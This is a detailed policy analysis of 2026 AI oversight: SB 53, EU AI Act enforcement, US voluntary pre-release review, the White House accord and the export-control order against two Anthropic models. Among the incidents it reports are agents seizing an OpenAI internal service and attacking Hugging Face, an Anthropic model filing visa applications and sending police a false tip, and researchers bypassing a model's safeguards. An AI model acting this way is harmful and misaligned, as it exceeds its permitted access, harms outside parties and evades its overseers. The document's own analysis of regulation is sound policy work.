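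Supporters of Trump's executive order on AI argue that AI companies serve the whole country and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) replied that the order threatened laws that protect the public, including the state's rules on frontier models. Governor Newsom has since argued that the states are filling a gap left by the federal government. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws despite the order.

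An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge to block the law, or Congress would have to pass one of the bills that would override state laws. The free-speech argument has some force against the parts of SB 53 that make companies publish their views on risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report publicly on how they moderate content. The requirement to file confidential incident reports seems easier to defend, since governments require factual reports from many industries.

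SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, even if no reports go to California under that standard. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could prevent the developer from reporting an incident to the state.

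## The European Union's powers over the most capable models

On paper, the European Union's AI Office can demand a developer's logs and hold up a release. California's emergency services office can read developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it neither of these powers. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American companies.

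All these companies must document their models. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the dangers they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely (the definition is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). Because this definition leaves a lot open to argument, the Act also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration would reach the EU threshold in three days, compared with 29 for California's.

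The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computing for a flagship training run in advance, so the notice can be due well before training ends, and perhaps before it starts. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the AI Office learns from it that a powerful model is coming, but not whether anything has gone wrong.

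The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer must then wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

The threshold of 10^25 may soon be too low. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its power to update it.

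### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines for these reports in its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
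|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow in the updates due at least every four weeks, or in the final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 requires much less detail.

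The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so on this reading its first report was due by 25 July, four days after it told the public. A stricter reading could put the deadline earlier, because responders had found on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own internal software services. If that was already a "serious" breach, a term the Code leaves open to interpretation, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents began compromising Hugging Face.

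*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

The Code is weaker on faults that staff catch in time. In the earlier example, an engineer catches a model copying files during training. Unless the files include the model's weights, this is probably what the Code calls a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but they don't have to report each one.

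### What a company gains and owes by signing

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta has not. Meta has the same duties under the Act as the others, but it must find another way to show that it meets them. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories and has told other companies to expect more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the Act.

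In return, a signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it also submits a report with test results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, which could give officials useful warning.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, which is a weakness because officials have no guaranteed time to read it before release. A company acting in good faith can submit an interim version and send the full report up to 15 business days later. It may also redact whatever its own country's national security laws require, so an American secrecy order could keep the most worrying findings from the AI Office.

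### From a request for documents to a recall

The European Commission has escalating powers over developers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request a developer's safety documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is obeying the Act. That information could include training logs.

If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can run its own tests of the model under *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see what they test.

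Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a company meet its basic obligations, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the company to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

An evaluation could take months, so the 2026 regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can respond to an apparent breach of the Act by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. None of these provisions mentions stopping a training run. "Mitigation measures" might include this, but no court has ruled on it.

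*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the safety rules or for refusing information or access. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

### The company's right to reply and to sue

When the Commission requests information, it must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the possible fine. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents the findings are based on. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, provided they keep rivals' secrets from the company. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose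 a fine. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company can also ask the EU courts to annul other binding decisions, such as an interim order to keep a model off the market. Under the EU treaties, suing does not suspend the decision unless a judge agrees, so a model could stay off the market while the case continues.

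### Enforcement since August 2026

The developers' duties had applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it moved the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is built into regulated products. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal for the package would also give the AI Office sole supervision of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

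The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

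Officials then took a tougher tone. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, said the requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that had entered three organisations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were new letters or part of the August batch.

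On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026).

The only publicly known uses of the new powers are requests for information. The Commission has not announced any evaluation, order or fine, while an American export-control order has already taken two Anthropic models offline. Four months is too short to conclude that the EU's powers are ineffective. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining that power, but imposed no fines in the first year. According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fall short. These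 dialogues may get answers sooner than a legal fight would, but outsiders can't see what the companies have agreed to change.

### Whether 36 people are enough

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had backed a call for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. They also wanted faster hiring and much higher pay, as at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from the leading developers. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

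Defenders of the system can answer that officials mainly check work done by the companies, which must test their own models and hand over the results. If the drafters were right to expect 5 to 15 companies, 36 people would be about two to seven per company, which seems enough to read reports and ask follow-up questions.

The Commission's capacity looks much more limited in an emergency. Officials deciding whether to order interim measures over the July attack would have had to interpret tens of thousands of agent messages in days. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Many of the best evaluators make their living from contracts with developers, and the Commission must consider any such contracts from at least the past 12 months when it judges an expert's independence.

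### Models that never reach Europe

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act regulates models on the EU market. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. This exclusion appears to apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

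The case for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because it was already on sale. It was running with reduced safeguards, but the Code generally treats a stripped-down version of an advanced model as part of the same model. Cornelißen reported that the Commission would not say which versions are available in the EU, so there is still some doubt about the facts. OpenAI could also argue that the attack happened three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone for it.

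The Commission has a narrower argument for covering models that stay inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to systemic-risk models. This could cover a model that a company's staff use in Paris or Dublin, but probably not one that they use only in San Francisco, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use requires that use to be "in the Union".

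When a model reaches Europe, it matters less where it was trained. The developer must assess risks from the model's development as well as its sale, and the Code covers the model's whole life, including the period before release. A fine based on worldwide turnover is also hard for a company with European customers to ignore. But Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter an American data centre uninvited, so officials rely on the developer to supply the evidence and give them access to the model. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model out of Europe. The Commission would then have little power over that model, even though an agent that escaped from a training run in the United States could still attack a European hospital.

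## Voluntary federal review before release in the United States

Unlike European officials, who can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, American officials mostly have to ask. During 2026 the federal government developed a system for examining the most capable models before release. Developers could formally decline to take part at every stage, but critics and supporters disagree about how free they were to do so.

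### Mythos and the testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company limited it to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had added another 150 organisations by 2 June. With a few weeks' early access, defenders such as banks can find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals get the model.

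The government could already test such models through CAISI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

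On 5 May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions are useful because a model trained to refuse hacking requests can look harmless in a test even if a determined user could get around the refusals and do serious damage.

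The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to demand a model from a developer that has not signed one. The earlier two agreements gave NIST access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording seems to exclude a model a company keeps for its own research, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier agreements also did not provide for publishing the results.

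### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities" against a threshold that is also classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-making agency, decides whether a model meets the threshold. The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. A model that meets the threshold is a covered frontier model.

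The order has no other definition, so a model does not qualify simply because it took a lot of compute to train, has many users, can help someone make a biological weapon, or has deceived its developer.

The framework lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners
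- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September at the earliest. The order sets no interval between that date in October and general sale, and gives officials no say over when general sale begins. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that handed over the model on 30 September would still meet the order's wording.

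Much of the order is about cyber defence. Section 2 tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed.

The NSA judges how dangerous these models are on behalf of a government that also wants to use them. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

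Defenders of the order rely most on section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because section 5 expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

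The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order also creates no duty to report a fault, so in the earlier example of a model copying files during training, the company would not have to tell any federal body.

### The GPT-5.6 release

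OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due. It had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. The company announced that, "at their request," it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

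The twelve-day delay is modest, but the order does not describe this kind of delay. Section 3 covers giving the government access to a model before trusted partners get it. In this case, the trusted partners already had the model, and officials were delaying its release to everyone else.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of organisations with approved early access at roughly 100 and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, so a smaller company could fall behind a competitor without learning why it was excluded.

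The clearance also shows how little a review of a model can reveal about its developer. Even a perfect measurement of GPT-5.6's hacking ability would not have shown officials that OpenAI's test environment was not secure. They approved the release three days after OpenAI discovered the agents' takeover of an internal service, and three days before agents, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, began the attack on Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether officials had heard about the takeover by then.

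### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would begin using the framework, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

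Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had seen the review framework's rules, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

By 3 September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. It had not been made public by mid-October either.

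According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would remove one of the few outside checks that worked that summer, the UK AI Security Institute's testing of OpenAI's models.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She objects to unlimited discretion and argues that the government could publish much more without giving away secrets. For decades, for example, export rules have specified which encryption key lengths and hardware speeds trigger a review, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Similar public criteria for AI would let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will need review.

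A screen based on computing power would be easy to apply, but De Mooy warns that it would be a poor measure of danger. A developer can change a model's capabilities through later training that uses little computing power.

She would also set a maximum period for review. After that, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get annual figures on how many models the government had reviewed, for how long and with what result. The GPT-5.6 review had none of these features, so if officials had still been undecided in September, OpenAI would have had no published rule to cite.

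The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it. No outside expert is involved, so an error could easily go unnoticed. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors and leaving the final decision with security-cleared agencies. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

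These centres do not depend on developers for money, so they are more independent of the companies than most private evaluators are. They are less clearly independent of the NSA, because they work under contract to its parent department, the Defense Department. An extra assessor would also use some of the 30 days.

### The argument that this is licensing

A licensing system forbids an activity without official permission and punishes those who go ahead anyway. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration created the equivalent without a statute by deciding what standards models had to meet, who could have early access and when the models could be released to the public.

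Section 3 contains no penalty, but on this account the export-control order against Anthropic implied one. Two weeks before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI had watched the government take a competitor's models offline, so a request from the same government carried a threat, whether or not any official voiced it.

The think tank worries more about favouritism. A president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's because his family had invested in the first company. Before an election, officials could also name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's. These examples are hypothetical. But with secret criteria and no published list of partners, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism.

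The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of that power would require public disclosure, a company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

An informal system can leave a company worse off than a formal one. A company refused a licence can challenge that decision in court, but one that has agreed to a request may have nothing to challenge. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

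### The case that it is cooperation

Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order when Trump signed it. Two months before that, Anthropic had already restricted Mythos. A developer has its own reasons to hold back a dangerous model, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

Companies have some incentives to take part. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to collaborate more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies, but also to face more probing questions about how they build and test their models. De Mooy suggests that a developer could advertise that its model had completed the government's review, which might reassure cautious customers. She also points out that an executive order cannot by itself create a mandatory scheme, so the framework gives the government no statutory power to make a company hand over a model.

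Supporters in the administration present voluntary review as a deliberate choice. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary system can start in weeks, and officials can revise it as models change, while Congress would take much longer to pass or amend a statute.

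The companies' praise is weak evidence that they took part freely, because a company that feared the government would also have reason to praise the order. Altman's "bad news" remark is more useful evidence. It suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the limited launch itself, but it does not show what would have happened if the company had refused. If a developer declined a request, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, that would be clear evidence that the review is voluntary.

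For now, the GPT-5.6 release looks closer to licensing than to cooperation, because OpenAI changed its launch plan at officials' request and waited for their approval before going further. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April is a much better example of a voluntary safeguard.

### The White House accord of 29 September

After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Trump secured a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed it on 29 September. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the accord calls for.

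| Layer | Who does the work | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Teams that run the company's controls | Board committee |
| Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | A separate internal team | Board committee |
| Assess the controls independently | An outside auditor or evaluator | Board committee |
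| Oversee the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed | An independent committee of the board | Nobody outside the company |

The accord covers more kinds of danger than Executive Order 14409, including biological and chemical risks and problems with a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. It also applies during training. The second layer, an internal team that checks the controls, might have helped OpenAI in particular, because that team should have noticed that the company's monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The fourth layer could get bad news to directors when executives are more concerned with a release date.

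But the accord does not require a company to tell any government body what its auditors find, and it has no penalty for skipping a layer. Directors who learned of a serious fault could decide to fix it quietly and carry on training. An outside auditor would also know about the fault, but it reports to the same board committee.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which a future legislature could copy.

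A public promise can have legal effects even without a penalty clause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices. It might try the same argument against a company that advertised the accord's safeguards but did not have them. The case would be harder to make if the company had never used the promise to win customers.

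### The October demand for immediate disclosure

Within two weeks the administration was demanding more than the accord required. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with members including Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Five days later, Anthropic told the force about incidents it had discovered in late September. During testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. Separately, police in Philadelphia reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

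Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the force responded by saying companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The force did not define an incident or set out any penalty.

This demand has a weak legal basis. The force called disclosure a national security obligation and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but cited no statute. If the memorandum is the September accord, it is an odd source for such a duty, because the accord's checks end with the board. A press statement carries less legal weight than an executive order, and even an executive order cannot create new duties without authority from Congress.

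Companies may well comply anyway, because the force's co-chairs include FTC head Andrew Ferguson and senior Pentagon official Emil Michael, whose agencies can investigate developers or buy from them. As with the GPT-5.6 release, officials with power over a company made a demand that no published rule explained.

The demand may still shorten delays. Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October, roughly two weeks after the discovery and five months after the first application. A strict reading of "immediately" would have required it to do so in September. But no deadline that runs from discovery would have revealed the May application to the department before late September, when the company discovered it.

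### CAISI's new name and its ties to the White House

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce Department official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

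In November the Associated Press said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

CAISI was in a poor position to resist political pressure. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

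The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of models. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told it to stop within days of the June executive order, and in August members of Congress began asking about the lack of published assessments. By then, OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

Some people told the Associated Press that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. That is plausible, since CAISSI has no formal powers and can stop a dangerous release only by persuading someone who does. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Published reports would let outsiders compare what the testers found with what the White House did. Without them, the public might never learn that the White House had approved a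 model despite CAISSI's warning that it was dangerous.

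## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, can only advise, but the department also runs the country's export controls. In June 2026 it used those controls, in a private letter, to take two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. It sent the letter almost two months before the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models.

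### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Like April's Mythos model, Mythos 5 went only to a limited group of organisations. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping hackers. The US government had helped test those safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

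Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened next. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," as IAPP reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow weakness, for which officials had offered only verbal evidence,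 and called the episode a misunderstanding. Anthropic had only hours to respond, even on the government's account, and its customers had no notice.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect at once. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States, among them some of Anthropic's staff.

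Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston connects from an American address. Serving an American bank could also have violated the order if one of its analysts was Canadian. So Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night.

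Talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, explaining that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks (Frenkel and Swanson, *The New York Times*). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

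### How a private letter can bind a company

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them, mostly through a public list of items that need a licence for some destinations. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of some AI models on that list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

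Without a listing to rely on, Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the bureau informs one company that it now needs a licence for a transaction that previously did not need one. The bureau doesn't publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it has regularly sent them to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner.

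One of the two sources of authority Lutnick cited was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve the military-intelligence agencies of China, Russia or certain other countries. The bureau reviews applications under this section with a presumption of refusal, so an application from Anthropic was unlikely to succeed.

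The other was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export." An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

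Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," and subsection (a) calls for a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. On a plain reading, an interim control lets Commerce act before it has written a regulation, but the government must still identify the technology first.

The order covers foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India, the law treats it as an export to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

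The penalties explain why Anthropic obeyed the order within hours even though it thought the order was wrong. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. As of January 2025, the maximum civil fine was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If the government counted each foreign customer as a separate violation, the fines for 10,000 customers could have reached $3.7 billion. The bureau can also bar a violator from exporting.

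### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone uses Fable 5, the model runs in a data centre and sends back only its answer, so the customer never receives the weights. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, a company releases technology when a foreigner's inspection of an item "reveals" the technology, or when the company and the foreigner exchange it in speech or writing. It isn't obvious that a chat with a model meets either condition.

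*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. But a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. It might also prevent some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards from accessing the weights.

The government's best argument for applying the order to customers is probably distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory can acquire some of the model's abilities this way without access to its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If abilities can be copied through answers, a law that covers only copied files will miss much of what matters to national security. Distillation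 also gives some reason to apply the order worldwide, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore or San Francisco.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to reconcile with the bureau's own rules. In 2016 the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. Object code is what a computer produces from a programmer's source code, and people can barely read it, but a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original. Distillation is a similarly slow and indirect way of copying, so by the same reasoning the mere chance of it should not make access to a model a release.

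The comparison helps Anthropic less with customers overseas, because the exception for object code covers foreigners inside the United States, while sending a program abroad can still be an export. Its better argument for those customers is that it sends them answers and keeps the program in the United States.

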